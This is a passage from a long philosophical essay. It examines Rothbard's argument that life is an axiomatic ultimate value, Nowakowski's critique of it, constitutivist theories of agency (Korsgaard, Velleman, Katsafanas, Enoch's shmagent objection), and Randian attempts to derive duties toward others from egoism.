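Rothbard makes his argument about life in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that is included in Mises Daily's *A Crusoe Social Philosophy*. He imagines Robinson Crusoe on his island with no memory, who must learn from scratch what he wants and how to get it. Crusoe is about to pick some tasty-looking mushrooms when another castaway shouts that they are poisonous, so Crusoe picks berries instead. Rothbard says both men have taken for granted that poison is bad because it threatens health and survival. He finds the basis of an ethic in this unspoken agreement.

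He then supposes that Crusoe had eaten the mushrooms. If Crusoe did not know they were poisonous, he made a mistake, possibly a tragic one. If he knew, and ate them for a thrill or because he cared very little about the future, his decision was "objectively immoral".

The first verdict needs no ethics, since Crusoe wanted food that would keep him alive and chose food that would not. The second is much stronger, because Crusoe did what he meant to do. Rothbard recognizes that he must explain why life should be an objective ultimate value. He argues that anyone who takes part in a discussion, including one about values, is "alive and affirming life". Someone really opposed to life, he says, would have no business in the discussion, or in continuing to live. He concludes that the opponent affirms life while arguing against it, so preserving and furthering one's life is "an incontestable axiom".

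The phrase "alive and affirming life" joins two claims that need different support. Being alive is a condition of arguing, just as acting is, so anyone who says "I am not alive" refutes himself. But the opponent says that his life has no value, or at least not the highest value, and it is not obvious that he can say this only if it is false.

Rothbard's own standards for axioms also count against his argument. One of the four that Linsbichler finds in Rothbard's writings on method is that nobody could conceive of the axiom being false. Rothbard thought the action axiom met this standard, because we cannot imagine a world in which people exist but do not act. But we can easily imagine people, such as Helen, who do not regard their own lives as the highest value.

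### Nowakowski's reconstruction

Paweł Nowakowski (2024), in *A praxeology of the value of life*, examines the argument in more detail than anyone else discussed here, and he does so using the economic theory that Rothbard accepted. He reconstructs it like this:

1. If someone is really against life, he has no reason to argue about values or to stay alive.
2. If he argues, he is alive.
3. If he stays alive, he affirms life.
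4. Therefore he is not really against life, and it is an axiom that life has objective and ultimate value.

Nowakowski compares this reasoning to *modus tollens*, the rule that "if p, then q" and "not q" together imply "not p". Let p be "he is really against life" and q be "he has no reason to stay alive, and so ends his life". The opponent is alive and arguing, so q is false, and therefore p is false. The form is valid, so Nowakowski disputes the premises.

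Nowakowski changes the story to challenge the third premise. Crusoe now eats the poisonous mushrooms because he wants to die, and while he waits for them to take effect, he tries to convince a visitor that life is bad. He is alive, but he is doing nothing to preserve or further his life. Rothbard cannot object that a sincere opponent of life would have acted on his opinion, because Crusoe has done so. Nowakowski concludes that Crusoe is using what remains of his life merely as a means of arguing against it.

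The example refutes the premise in the sense Rothbard needs. A defender could say that Crusoe values his last hours, since he has found a use for them. But "affirming life" would then mean only finding some use for being alive, which people can do without treating life as their ultimate value.

Nowakowski challenges the first premise by supposing that Crusoe opposes life in general, not just his own. Crusoe then has a reason to argue, because he wants the visitor to agree with him. He can be sincere and still rely on persuasion, since he may also believe that other people have rights.

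This explains why an opponent of life might argue, but the poisoned man is an unusual case, and Rothbard could say that most people who call life worthless take good care of themselves. Nowakowski answers with the Austrian economists' theory of time preference, which holds that people prefer satisfaction sooner but will wait for something better, some longer than others. Rothbard writes as if a real opponent of life must want to die immediately. Nowakowski says that this either ignores time preference or assumes that the opponent is as impatient as a person can be. Oddly, Rothbard gave a very high time preference as one of the bad motives for eating the mushrooms.

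The theory of time preference may not be essential here. Someone whose only end was death would gain nothing by waiting, however patient he was. Waiting makes sense only if he also has some other end, and that end already explains why he is still alive. Helen, for example, stays alive this week to finish mending her friend's clock, without thinking that life is the highest value.

Nowakowski's real-world example is people who plan for months to die for a cause. They do not think their lives are worthless, and they look after themselves in the meantime because the plan depends on it, but they treat their lives as a means to an end they rank higher. Some of them expect eternal life as a reward, but this does not show that they value life in the relevant sense, because Rothbard's argument is about life on the island. The research Nowakowski cites on how long such preparation takes covers lone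 attackers in general, not only those who meant to die, so it is weak evidence about this group. But his argument requires only that such a person be possible, and nobody doubts that some have existed.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. *Modus tollens* shows at most that the opponent is not really against life. He could still be indifferent to it, or like it only moderately. Nowakowski borrows an example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who sometimes goes to the opera and thinks it a valuable activity, though it may not move him. His going does not show that he values it himself, and Nowakowski suggests that people can likewise take part in their own lives without valuing them.

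### What staying alive demonstrates

Nowakowski traces the mistake to an idea that Rothbard brought into ethics from economics. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), Rothbard introduced the principle of demonstrated preference, which holds that a choice shows what the chooser ranked higher at that moment. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, we can infer that he ranked the concert higher. On this principle, what people do reveals their preferences better than what they say, which is how Rothbard could claim that an opponent of life "really" affirms it.

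The principle works well enough for economics, where "value" can simply mean rank. In ethics the word usually means more. Nowakowski gives the example of an addict who takes a drug but believes it is harmful and wishes he did not want it. His choice demonstrates a preference for the drug, yet it would be strange to call the drug one of his values.

The choice also ranks only the options the person had in mind, as a Mises Institute article on the principle explains. Someone who argues over dinner about the value of life is probably choosing between arguing and changing the subject. If dying has not occurred to him as an option, his choice does not rank life above anything. So Nowakowski may be too generous when he allows that Rothbard has at least proved that arguing shows a person values life "to some extent".

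An observer also cannot read the person's goal from his behaviour alone. Megger (2024), in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who notes that someone who signs a contract might be joking or practising his handwriting. Likewise, a man who argues against life may want to win, to pass the time or to find out whether he is right. Rothbard has no ground for treating love of life as the motive behind all of these.

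Now suppose Crusoe does consider dying and chooses to live. The table compares two versions of him, one of whom ranks his own life third.

| Rank | First Crusoe | Second Crusoe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday's safe return home | His own life |
| 2 | A chart of the reefs for other sailors | Friday's safe return home |
| 3 | His own life | A chart of the reefs for other sailors |
| 4 | A dry cabin | A dry cabin |

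Both men pick the berries. The first Crusoe would like to live, and he also has to live long enough to build Friday's boat and finish the chart. If a visitor asks him whether life is the highest value, he can truthfully say no and go on eating. The rankings lead to different choices only when life conflicts with a higher end. Suppose the boat and the chart are finished, Crusoe and Friday both have a deadly fever, and there is only enough medicine for one. The first Crusoe gives it to Friday, and the second takes it himself. Until then, an observer of all their choices might be unable to tell their rankings apart.

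Crusoe's choice of berries shows that he ranked living above dying at that moment. For life to be his ultimate value, he would have to rank it above every other end, and for preserving life to be a lasting axiom, he would have to do so at all times. Rothbard denied that this can be inferred from such a choice. He criticised the economist Paul Samuelson for assuming that people's rankings stay the same, and wrote that an action reveals only "part of a man's preference scale at that time".

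Even a complete and permanent ranking with life at the top would only be a fact about Crusoe. To conclude that he ought to rank life first, we need a further premise, either that people ought to keep the rankings they have or that this one is correct. Rothbard said elsewhere that praxeology cannot establish ethical judgments, but he seems to have forgotten this in his argument about life.

The blogger Brian (2014) adds in *Critique of Murray Rothbard's "The Ethics of Liberty"* that we can't infer anyone else's ranking from one person's. Just as a man can enjoy vanilla ice cream while saying that some people dislike it, he can prefer to live while saying that some people do not. Rothbard could answer that he was addressing people who deny the value of their own lives, not people who describe the tastes of others. But he wanted an ethic for everyone, and his argument does not apply to people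 who don't join the discussion.

### Natural law without the axiom

Rothbard's defenders could give up the axiom, because he also argued from natural law, the principles of conduct that reason can discover from human nature. Fusillo, in *Rothbard Philosopher of Law*, describes Rothbard's project as a secular version of the approach of Thomas Aquinas and other medieval and early modern Catholic thinkers, who looked for these principles in basic human inclinations. According to Mises Wire's *Underlying the Connection Between Aristotelian Ethics and Austrian Economics*, natural law identifies the ends that suit human nature and that people therefore ought to have, whereas praxeology takes people's ends as given.

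On this view, it is wrong for Crusoe to eat the mushrooms because poison is bad for a human being, whatever he thinks of life. The argument does not rely on anyone's preferences, so Nowakowski's examples do not affect it. Rothbard sometimes argued like this without the axiom. An article in Reason (2014) observes that in *For a New Liberty* he defended freedom as something that human nature requires, and did not ask why we should care about human flourishing.

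But someone who does ask needs an answer, and in *The Ethics of Liberty* that answer was the axiom. Without it, natural law has to assume that people ought to pursue the ends that suit their nature. Rothbard may hope that the agreement between the two castaways makes this assumption unnecessary. But their agreement could be just that both want to live, and then the warning about the mushrooms is a conditional ought. Brian remarks that even if two billion people agreed about the value of life, it would not follow that everyone does.

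It is also unclear what the natural-law standard requires. Rothbard says that people should choose life "in duration and quality", but Brian points out that most people must sometimes choose between the two. Moen's patient, for example, could gain a few months from a medicine that would make him poor and nauseous. If he argues about it with his doctor, both are alive and each can claim to be defending life. The axiom cannot settle their disagreement, and natural law can do so only with an account of how much a longer life is worth compared with a better one.

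Nowakowski thinks the failure of the axiom need not damage Rothbard's political theory, which rests mainly on the claim that each person owns himself. But that claim has a similar weakness. Rothbard infers it partly from the fact that each person naturally controls his own body, and the philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that this confuses controlling something with having a right to it.

### Whether arguing commits a person to life

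Another defence is that Rothbard was talking about conduct, not preferences. When he says that an opponent of life would have "no business" in the discussion, he seems to be criticising the opponent as we might criticise a man who makes a promise he does not intend to keep. The promise binds the man whatever he secretly prefers, and perhaps arguing similarly commits a person to the value of life.

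Hoppe reads Rothbard this way. In a passage that Nowakowski quotes, Hoppe says that anyone who disputes what they must presuppose in order to argue falls into "a practical self-contradiction", a principle he had already used to defend property rights. Lopez and Esfeld (2025) offer some indirect support, since they maintain that we can identify behaviour as action only by taking a normative stance towards it. If acting involves answering to norms, it would not be surprising if arguing did too.

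This is a better reading, because commitments can bind people who would rather not have them. But someone who wants to finish an argument is committed only to staying alive until it is over, as anyone with an end is committed to the necessary means. He can escape even that commitment by giving up the argument. The poisoned man can also meet it, if the poison is slow enough for him to finish arguing.

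Using something to make an argument also does not commit a person to its value. A woman may need to drive to a council meeting to argue that the town should ban cars. Some of her neighbours may call her a hypocrite, but her driving does not show that the town would be wrong to ban cars. Similarly, the opponent of life needs to be alive to make his case, but this does not show that his case is wrong.

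A defender would do better to appeal to something people try to achieve by arguing. The legal philosopher John Finnis used a self-refutation argument to defend the value of knowledge. He held that anyone who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having must think it worthwhile to get the truth about that question. This is more convincing than Rothbard's argument, because people who argue sincerely aim at the truth but do not usually argue in order to stay alive. A sceptic could still say that he cares about the truth only while arguing, or only about this one question.

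## Aims said to belong to agency itself

Finnis's defence of knowledge relies on an aim that comes with an activity, since nobody can argue sincerely without caring about the truth. Constitutivists extend this idea to action in general. They hold that certain norms apply to people simply because they act, and that we can find these norms by asking what makes behaviour an action. They look for a constitutive aim, which is an aim that something must have to count as an activity of a given kind, rather than an ultimate end like Aristotle's or Long's.

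### From chess to action

Chess is the usual example of an activity with a built-in aim. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, points out that someone who moves the pieces legally but doesn't try to reach checkmate, or at least a draw, is not playing chess. Every game of chess involves this aim, and having it is part of what makes the activity chess. The aim also provides a standard for judging moves, since a move that brings a player closer to checkmate is to that extent good.

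Black's argument about Fischer needed the separate premise that Fischer wanted to checkmate his opponent. If Katsafanas is right, anyone playing chess has this aim, so advice about the winning move applies to every player.

Players have other aims too. One may pass up a checkmate in two moves to prolong the game, and another may play to lose. Katsafanas replies that a person who plays to lose is playing a variant of chess, in which a further aim overrules the usual one. Such a reply could protect almost any proposed aim from counterexamples, so it needs support from the particular case. Chess provides it because losing on purpose makes sense only in a game that people normally try to win.

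Katsafanas gets from aims to reasons through a principle he calls Success, on which aiming at something makes it a standard of success for your action and gives you reasons to act. Mises could accept the first half, since a gardener whose tomatoes rot has failed at what he was trying to do. The second half is already normative, so constitutivism does not derive an "ought" from purely descriptive premises. Katsafanas admits that constitutivists have to assume something like Success, but he considers it a modest assumption that people with very different ends could share.

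If action itself had a constitutive aim, then by Success everyone would share some reasons, whatever else they wanted. Katsafanas illustrates the appeal of this idea with Allen, who wants to murder his uncle for revenge and the inheritance, feels no compunction, and is sure that nobody will catch him. Most of us think Allen has a reason not to do it. If reasons depend on what a person wants, it is hard to see what that reason could be, and if they do not, it is hard to see how it could move him. A constitutive aim would solve both problems, because Allen would have it simply by acting. But whether it gave him a reason to spare his uncle would depend on what the aim was.

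### Korsgaard on unity and humanity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, develops an argument of Kant's. In outline it runs as follows:

1. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. To answer, she needs a principle for deciding which desires to act on.
3. The principle expresses a practical identity, which is a description under which she values herself, such as "musician" or "mother".
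4. She could give up any one of these identities, but not all of them, because she would then have no reasons and could not act.
5. She needs an identity because she is human, and so reflects on her desires.
6. So if she takes any identity to give her reasons, she has to value her humanity, which is the source of them all.

Korsgaard concludes that "you must endorse your own humanity if you are to act at all".

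In a later book, *Self-Constitution* (2009), she puts more weight on unity. A movement is your action only if it comes from you as a whole and not just from one of your desires, and you become a whole by choosing on a principle. On Katsafanas's reconstruction, only Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that we should act only on principles we could will as laws, unifies an agent completely. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* criticizes her notion of unity, and Allen's case gives one reason to doubt it. A man who spends a year patiently planning a murder seems at least as unified as one who keeps changing his mind about it.

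The first two steps of the earlier argument describe deliberation well, but they allow any principle. Korsgaard acknowledges that these steps don't settle which law a person should follow. Someone may treat whatever she wants at the moment as a reason, or she may consider only her own interests over her whole life. If Allen did the second, he would have a law in Korsgaard's sense, but not what she calls the moral law, which allows only principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together.

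The argument therefore depends on the step to humanity. As Korsgaard presents Kant's reasoning, we take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. But someone can give a thing a status without having that status. The judges of a singing competition, for example, make one of the singers the winner without winning anything themselves. Ruth might also reject the starting point. If a friend asks why being a cellist gives her reasons, she will probably talk about the music, not her need for an identity.

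*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) reconsiders this part of Korsgaard's argument in light of work by Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton. But even if the argument succeeds, consistency alone does not require a person who values her own humanity to share other people's reasons, as Korsgaard concedes. Allen could therefore accept all six steps and still take no interest in his uncle.

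### Velleman on making sense to oneself

David Velleman, another American philosopher, begins with a feature of intentional action that many philosophers accept. Katsafanas sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. People who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. A woman walking to her office does not study her feet to find out where she is going.
2. The best explanation is that people want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by doing what they expect themselves to do.
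3. So part of what makes behaviour an action is that this desire helped to cause it.
4. So every action aims at self-understanding.
5. By Success, people have reason to do what makes sense to them.

Katsafanas illustrates the second step with a pot of coffee. He knows that he would like a cup, so if he went to the kitchen and poured one, he would understand what he was doing. If he poured the whole pot down the sink, he would be baffled. His desire to understand himself therefore inclines him to pour a cup.

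This is ingenious, but the first step has a simpler explanation. Perhaps the woman's decision to walk to her office is how she knows she is walking there. She would then have this knowledge whether or not she wanted it, and self-understanding would normally accompany action without being its aim.

Even if Velleman is right, his standard does little to protect Allen's uncle. Murder for money and revenge makes excellent sense to Allen, and a sudden act of mercy might puzzle him. Velleman himself thinks the norms he derives "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

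O'Neil objects to Rasmussen that an end served equally by all choices gives no basis for choosing among them. Constitutivists have an answer. Every chess player aims at checkmate, but many lose. Every action could likewise aim at unity or self-understanding, and some could fall short, since both come in degrees. Korsgaard and Velleman therefore hold that an action is better the more fully it achieves the aim.

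Katsafanas objects that Korsgaard and Velleman have not shown that anyone aims at complete unity or self-understanding. Someone can want to learn about the Second World War and be satisfied with one popular book. Likewise, a person may need some idea of what she is doing in order to act, without wanting to understand herself as deeply as possible. Katsafanas thinks both philosophers start from a modest account of action, which requires only some unity or self-understanding, but derive their norms from a much more demanding one.

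### Katsafanas on overcoming resistance

Katsafanas has his own theory, partly derived from Nietzsche, that action has two constitutive aims. One is to be active in what we do. An agent is fully active if he approves of his action and would still approve if he knew all the motives behind it. A man who avoids an acquaintance because of an anxiety he has not noticed is less active than one who snubs the acquaintance deliberately.

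The other aim is to encounter and overcome resistance. Katsafanas says he wants to write his chapter in a way that gives him difficulties to overcome, not merely to finish it. He argues that our actions come from drives, such as the sex drive, which aim at a kind of activity rather than a final result. No single achievement satisfies a drive, so we keep looking for new objects and obstacles.

This aim would have more content than Velleman's, but it is hard to believe that every action has it. It fits Ruth's work on a difficult concerto but not her weekly stop for petrol, which she would be glad to make without a queue. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* adds that the theory has trouble explaining why we have more reason to do some things than others. The theory also seems, again, to give Allen little reason not to kill his uncle. He knows exactly why he wants his uncle dead and approves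 of his motives, and the difficulty of the crime would count in its favour.

### Enoch's shmagent

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch objected to all theories of this kind. He imagines a "shmagent", who closely resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says agents must have. When a follower of Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he cannot be an agent without aiming to unify himself, he replies that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" and asks why he should be an agent.

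Katsafanas compares the shmagent with two people who like to move their rooks diagonally. If we object that this is not chess, they can say they are playing "shmess". To show that they ought to play chess instead, we would need a reason to prefer it, and the rules of chess do not contain one. Enoch argues that constitutivists similarly need a reason to be an agent, and that the aim of agency cannot provide one, because the shmagent does not have that aim.

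Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, because playing chess, giving it up and taking up something else are all intentional actions. It is also closed under reflection. A player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worthwhile, but considering whether agency is worthwhile already exercises agency, because it involves asking for reasons and weighing them. So anyone who seriously asks the shmagent's question is an agent. A being that was truly indifferent to reasons might utter the same words, but Ferrero thinks it would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot that had learned to recite them.

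Enoch also considered a shmagent who admits that he cannot leave the game of agency but plays it half-heartedly. Ferrero replies that this again treats agency too much like chess. A man forced at gunpoint to go through the motions of chess is only pretending to play, but he is really acting, because he is pretending on purpose.

Ferrero's reply succeeds if "agency" means only acting for reasons. It is much weaker if a constitutivist builds more into the word. In Katsafanas's example, if we define driving as operating a vehicle lawfully, every driver has a reason to obey the speed limit, but only because we have put the law into the definition. People who ignore the limit are still driving in the ordinary sense. Likewise, if action means movement governed by the categorical imperative, Allen can poison his uncle without performing an "action". Ferrero accepts that a shmagent could reject a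 particular conception of agency in this way. He also allows that the general concept, which nobody can escape, may be too thin to yield substantive norms.

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, tries to supply more content by asking what a fully rational agent would want. He tentatively suggests that such an agent would want there to be as much happiness as possible. Like Long in his defence of flourishing, he revises his judgments until they fit together. But these judgments concern what reason requires us to want, so Smith too starts with normative beliefs. Enoch examines his theory critically in *Constitutivism on Rabbits, Hats and Holy Grails* (2020).

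### Whether an unavoidable aim has authority

Enoch (2011) argues in *Shmagency revisited* that even if constitutivists found an aim that nobody can act without, it would not be enough, because "you inescapably do this" supports "you should do this" no better than "you actually do this" does. One of his examples is a reluctant patriot, who thinks patriotism unjustified but is still moved by the flag and the success of a local team. He has tried to stop caring and failed. Telling him that he does care, or that he cannot help it, does not answer his question of whether he should.

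Katsafanas replies that constitutivists begin with what people cannot help aiming at, not with what they cannot help doing. Someone who trips on a crack in the pavement has not succeeded or failed at anything, whereas an actor who stumbles on purpose can do it well or badly. Katsafanas adds that any aim, avoidable or not, gives a person a reason. If the aim is unavoidable, that shows only that everyone has the reason.

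This correction is fair, but it does not remove the difficulty. Unlike someone who trips, the patriot cares about something he thinks he should not care about, which is much like having an unwelcome aim. The reply therefore depends on Success, particularly its second half.

Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, uses an example to help separate the two halves. We know what makes a knife good, but we might have a compelling reason to destroy a perfect one if someone is using it as a weapon. Katsafanas considers the harder case of a terrorist who aims to achieve a political goal by inflicting mass casualties on civilians. A bomb that kills hundreds is a success by his standard, yet many philosophers would deny that he has any reason to plant it.

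Constitutivists could avoid this result by weakening Success, so that an activity's aim gives people reasons only if they have a reason to engage in the activity. The terrorist has no such reason, so his aim gives him no reasons. But constitutivists would then have to show that people have a reason to act at all, as Enoch demanded. Katsafanas suggests that this demand may make no sense, because action, unlike terrorism, is unavoidable.

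Another proposal uses the requirement that solved the detachment problem, that the terrorist ought either to take the means to his aim or to give up the aim. He can satisfy this by giving up the aim. Let A stand for acting and M for taking the means to action's constitutive aim. The requirement is then O(A → M). If A were true in every possible world, it would be true in every ideal one, and OM would follow. This is the best case for thinking that an unavoidable aim has special authority. But people can stop acting, by falling asleep or dying. If a person is no longer there to act in some ideal worlds, we can conclude only that she ought to take the means for as long as she acts.

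*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that constitutivists need not show that we have a reason to be agents, because the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they have no such reason. This seems right. A father has reasons to look after his child even if he had no reason to become a father. But his reasons come from the child's needs, whereas constitutivists have to derive an agent's reasons from the agent's own aim. The patriot still wants to know why he should pursue an aim he rejects.

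Ferrero does not claim to have answered this completely. He says that his argument disarms a sceptic about agency but does not refute him. It shows that nobody can raise the challenge from outside agency, but leaves open whether an agent who examines her own agency will find a reason for it. If she found none, she would face a paradox, because deliberately giving up agency at once would mean acting on a reason, which she had concluded she should not do. Ferrero takes this to show how unlike other activities agency is, but it is not a reason in favour of agency.

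The strategy may work better outside ethics. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, separates whether people can escape a norm's jurisdiction from whether they can escape its normative force, and argues that constitutivism suits norms of belief better than moral ones. If a man admits that all the evidence shows his team lost but says he believes it won, we doubt that he really believes it, whereas nobody doubts that Allen is acting when he ignores the moral objections to his plan.

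### Life as an aim of action

A defender of Rand could use constitutivism to avoid resting ethics on a choice to live. She could claim that staying alive is the constitutive aim of action, so everyone who acts must have it. Acting does require being alive, but a condition of an activity need not be its aim. Chess players need a board, but they do not play in order to preserve it, and they could play on a board that they intend to burn afterwards.

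If staying alive were a constitutive aim, every action would have it, so one exception would refute the claim. But Crusoe gives Friday the only dose of medicine, knowing that he himself will die, and some people plan for months to die for a cause. A defender could reply, as in the case of someone who plays chess to lose, that these people do aim at staying alive but a further aim overrules it. However, Crusoe is plainly still acting even though he makes no effort to survive, whereas a player who makes no effort to win has arguably stopped playing chess.

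Ferrero similarly says that a person deciding whether to end her life is asking for reasons, and so meets the standards of agency even if she decides against living. This describes Helen better than Khawaja's view that someone who rejects life gives up goal-directed action. But it also means that the standards of agency apply to Helen without determining whether she should live.

Other proposed aims survive the test that staying alive fails:

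| Proposed aim of action | Could someone who acts in order to die have it? | What kind of life does it favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | No | A long one |
| Taking the means to one's ends | Yes | Any life without conflicting plans |
| Making sense to oneself | Yes | One that fits the person's character, good or bad |
| Unity under a principle | Yes | A steady one |
| Approval that survives full knowledge of one's motives | Yes | A self-aware one |
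| Overcoming resistance | Yes | A difficult one |

Korsgaard's theory can even require such actions. She writes that people who lose a fundamental part of their identity are for practical purposes "dead or worse than dead", and that an obligation is unconditional when an agent would rather die than violate it. Galt's threat to kill himself makes good sense on this view, though it is hard to explain if survival is the standard.

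Korsgaard's claim that we must value our humanity does not by itself show that Helen has a reason to live, because valuing something does not always mean making it last as long as possible. A person can love a piece of music without wanting the performance to go on forever. To reach Kant's conclusion that suicide fails to respect humanity, Korsgaard would also have to show what valuing our humanity requires of us.

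The first aim in the table that survives, taking the means to one's ends, has the best claim to belong to all action. Katsafanas describes a minimal constitutivism that includes only this aim. To act is to try to bring something about, so anyone who acts is committed to taking the necessary means. This view allows people to go wrong by their own standards, as the woman does when she intends to catch her train but stays in her chair. Mises's scheme does not, because in it every action agrees perfectly with the person's scale of value.

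The American philosopher Sharon Street reaches a similar result by asking what it is to value something. On her account, someone who values an end must also value the means she knows to be necessary for it. We justify each of our values by appealing to others, and the most we can achieve is a "coherent web of interlocking values". On this view, the man who wants both to be a devoted father and to spend eleven months of the year at sea has a reason to change something. But neither Ruth nor the cellist who misses his daughter's birthday has a reason to live like the other.

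The remaining aims in the table rank some lives above others, but the ranking has little to do with how well people live. The doctor and the swindler may both be steady, self-aware men who make sense to themselves, and the swindler's life is probably more difficult. A constitutivist could rank the doctor higher by holding that action aims at justice, but people can act without that aim, as Allen does. If Allen has a reason to spare his uncle, it probably concerns the uncle, but these theories base it on what Allen is doing when he acts.

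## From one's own good to duties toward others

Suppose one of these arguments had proved that Allen, who is planning to murder his uncle, ought to pursue his own flourishing. We would know something about how Allen should live, but not what he owes his uncle. An ethics has to cover both, and most of us think that Allen ought to spare his uncle even if he would flourish after the murder.

Rand held both that people ought to serve their own interests and that everyone has rights to life, liberty and property, which nobody may violate by force or fraud. Long distinguishes three ways in which an egoist could connect these claims. A Hobbesian egoist respects other people's rights because doing so benefits him, which makes justice an instrumental means to a good life. An Aristotelian egoist treats justice as a constitutive means, because living justly is part of living well. A Kantian egoist argues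 that people who value their own interest must, to be consistent, let others pursue theirs, whether or not doing so benefits them. Long finds all three in Rand's writings. The Kantian argument is the least prominent there but the most ambitious, because it would apply to Allen even if murder benefited him.

### "Ought" for whom

Long sets out a Kantian argument in seven steps and says there are traces of it in Rand. The right-hand column shows the argument after he specifies whose "ought" each step contains.

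| Step | The argument | With the "ought" specified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone ought to pursue their own interest. | You ought(for you) to pursue your interest. |
| 2 | So it ought to be that everyone does this. | It ought(for you) to be that you do this. |
| 3 | So it ought not to be that anyone stops a person doing this. | It ought(for you) not to be that anyone stops you. |
| 4 | If I sacrifice you to my interest, I stop you pursuing yours. | The same. |
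| 5 | So in sacrificing you I bring about what ought not to be. | I bring about what ought(for you) not to be. |
| 6 | Nobody ought to bring about what ought not to be. | I ought(for you) not to bring about what ought(for you) not to be. |
| 7 | So I ought not to sacrifice you. | I ought(for you) not to sacrifice you. |

Long explains the subscripts with a trick that the Greek Sophists used: "This dog is yours, and this dog is a mother, so this dog is your mother." The dog is yours because you own it, and a mother because it has pups. The trick works only if we leave out these relations. Long thinks the argument above also leaves out a relation when it uses "ought". Rand held that nothing is simply valuable, only valuable to someone. In her ethics, what people ought to do depends on what is valuable to them, so her "ought" has to be agent-relative too.

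Read this way, the conclusion is only that it would be good for you if I did not sacrifice you. Allen can agree that it would be good for his uncle to stay alive. To give Allen a reason not to kill him, the argument would have to end with "Allen ought(for Allen) not to kill his uncle", and none of the seven steps turns one kind of "ought" into the other.

Long distinguishes agent-relative value from relative truth. He rejects the idea that a statement can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. The murder would be bad for Allen's uncle. If it would also be good for Allen, the two could agree on all the facts and still have conflicting reasons.

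We could avoid the problem by reading the first step to mean that everyone's pursuit of their own interest is valuable to everybody, or that it is simply valuable. Long points out that the first reading goes beyond egoism, while Rand rejected the second. Both also face a difficulty when my interest requires me to sacrifice you. If it ought to be that everyone pursues their own interest, then I bring about something that ought not to be whether I sacrifice you, which thwarts your pursuit, or hold back, which abandons mine. Rand could reply that the interests of rational people never conflict, as she believed, but then that claim, more than consistency, is what protects the uncle.

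A similar slip can happen with the word "right". Rand says that if people are to live on earth, it is right for them to use their minds and keep what they produce, and concludes that they have a right to do so. But it may be right for a chess player to capture her opponent's queen without her opponent having a duty to let her. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer also moved from "right" to "a right". Long thinks Spencer had more justification for doing so, because he presumably started from value that is not relative to anyone.

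A defence of Rand against Zwolinski, published by Students For Liberty, tries to supply the missing step. It argues that people need to think, act and consume what they produce, and that others can threaten this by censorship, kidnapping or enslavement. It concludes that such acts are wrong on principle and that their opposites are rights. This explains well why the victim has reason to object. But the need is the victim's, and the article infers what one person may not do from what harms another.

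### Respecting rights for one's own sake

Rand more often argues that respecting rights serves one's own life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defines a right as a moral principle that sanctions a person's freedom of action among other people. Rights are claims to be left alone, not to be given things. People need this freedom because they live by thinking and producing, and nobody can act on his own judgment at gunpoint. Those who respect others' freedom gain the benefits of trade, while looters depend on their victims.

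Respecting others' rights is sensible as a general policy. But Eric Mack and Antony Flew objected that in realistic situations a person may need to violate someone's rights to survive. Suppose Crusoe and Friday both have a fever, and the only dose of medicine belongs to Friday. If Crusoe's survival is the standard, it is hard to see why he should not steal the dose. Rand's defenders could treat this as an emergency in which the usual rules lapse, but then Friday loses his right to the medicine when he needs it.

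Allen's case is harder still, because he faces no emergency. In volume 5 of The Journal of Ayn Rand Studies (2003–04), the philosopher Michael Young argues that egoists have good reason not to prey on others, because many of the things people want depend on mutual trust, and someone who secretly preys on others cannot have the genuine recognition that people need. Young concedes that this may not support Rand's rule of never sacrificing anyone, but it supports a weaker rule against imposing costs that undermine trust. Huemer, replying in the same volume, defends his view that an egoist should accept "prudent predation", or harming others when it is safe and profitable. Their disagreement is partly about psychology, but even on Young's account, if nobody will ever know about the murder, the uncle is protected only by Allen's own need for trust and recognition.

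In his article in that volume, Mack identifies a habit in Randian ethics that he calls "the Shuffle". Many Randian arguments claim that human survival requires behaving in a certain way, and Mack complains that Randians switch between a causal and a conceptual reading of such claims. For example, if "survival requires productive work" is a causal claim, a swindler who lived to eighty-five is a counterexample. He isn't one on the conceptual reading, because his kind of life doesn't count as properly human survival. Switching between the readings makes the claim seem to have the factual support of the first while holding without exception, as it does on the second.

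Mack has another objection, which would hold even if crime never benefited the criminal. In *Honoring Ayn Rand* (2004), he considers Wesley, an official in *Atlas Shrugged* who exploits the work of Hank, a steel manufacturer. On the usual reading of Rand, the only reason Wesley ought not to enslave Hank is that doing so will not serve Wesley's ends. The enslavement is then wrong because it harms Wesley, and when Hank asserts his rights, he is in effect advising Wesley on how to look after himself.

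Long, in his essay for Cato Unbound, argues that whether Rand can ground respect for others' rights depends on what kind of means she takes justice to be. If it is a constitutive means, one person always has a reason not to enslave another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia raises a problem for this view. Suppose you step on someone's gouty toes out of spite. An egoist may say you should not have done it because spite and injustice are bad for you. Yet the act is unjust because of what it does to the other person. If you stepped on his toes to cure his gout, and it worked, it would not be unjust. So we need an account of what we owe the man with gout before we can say we damage our own lives by failing to give it to him.

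Some egoists reply that self-interest justifies a life of justice but need not be the motive for each just act. This makes the just person more likeable, since he need not be thinking of himself when he avoids stepping on someone's toes. But the encyclopedia observes that it doesn't explain why the victim is entitled to an apology, since by the egoist's reasoning wrongdoers might as well apologise to themselves.

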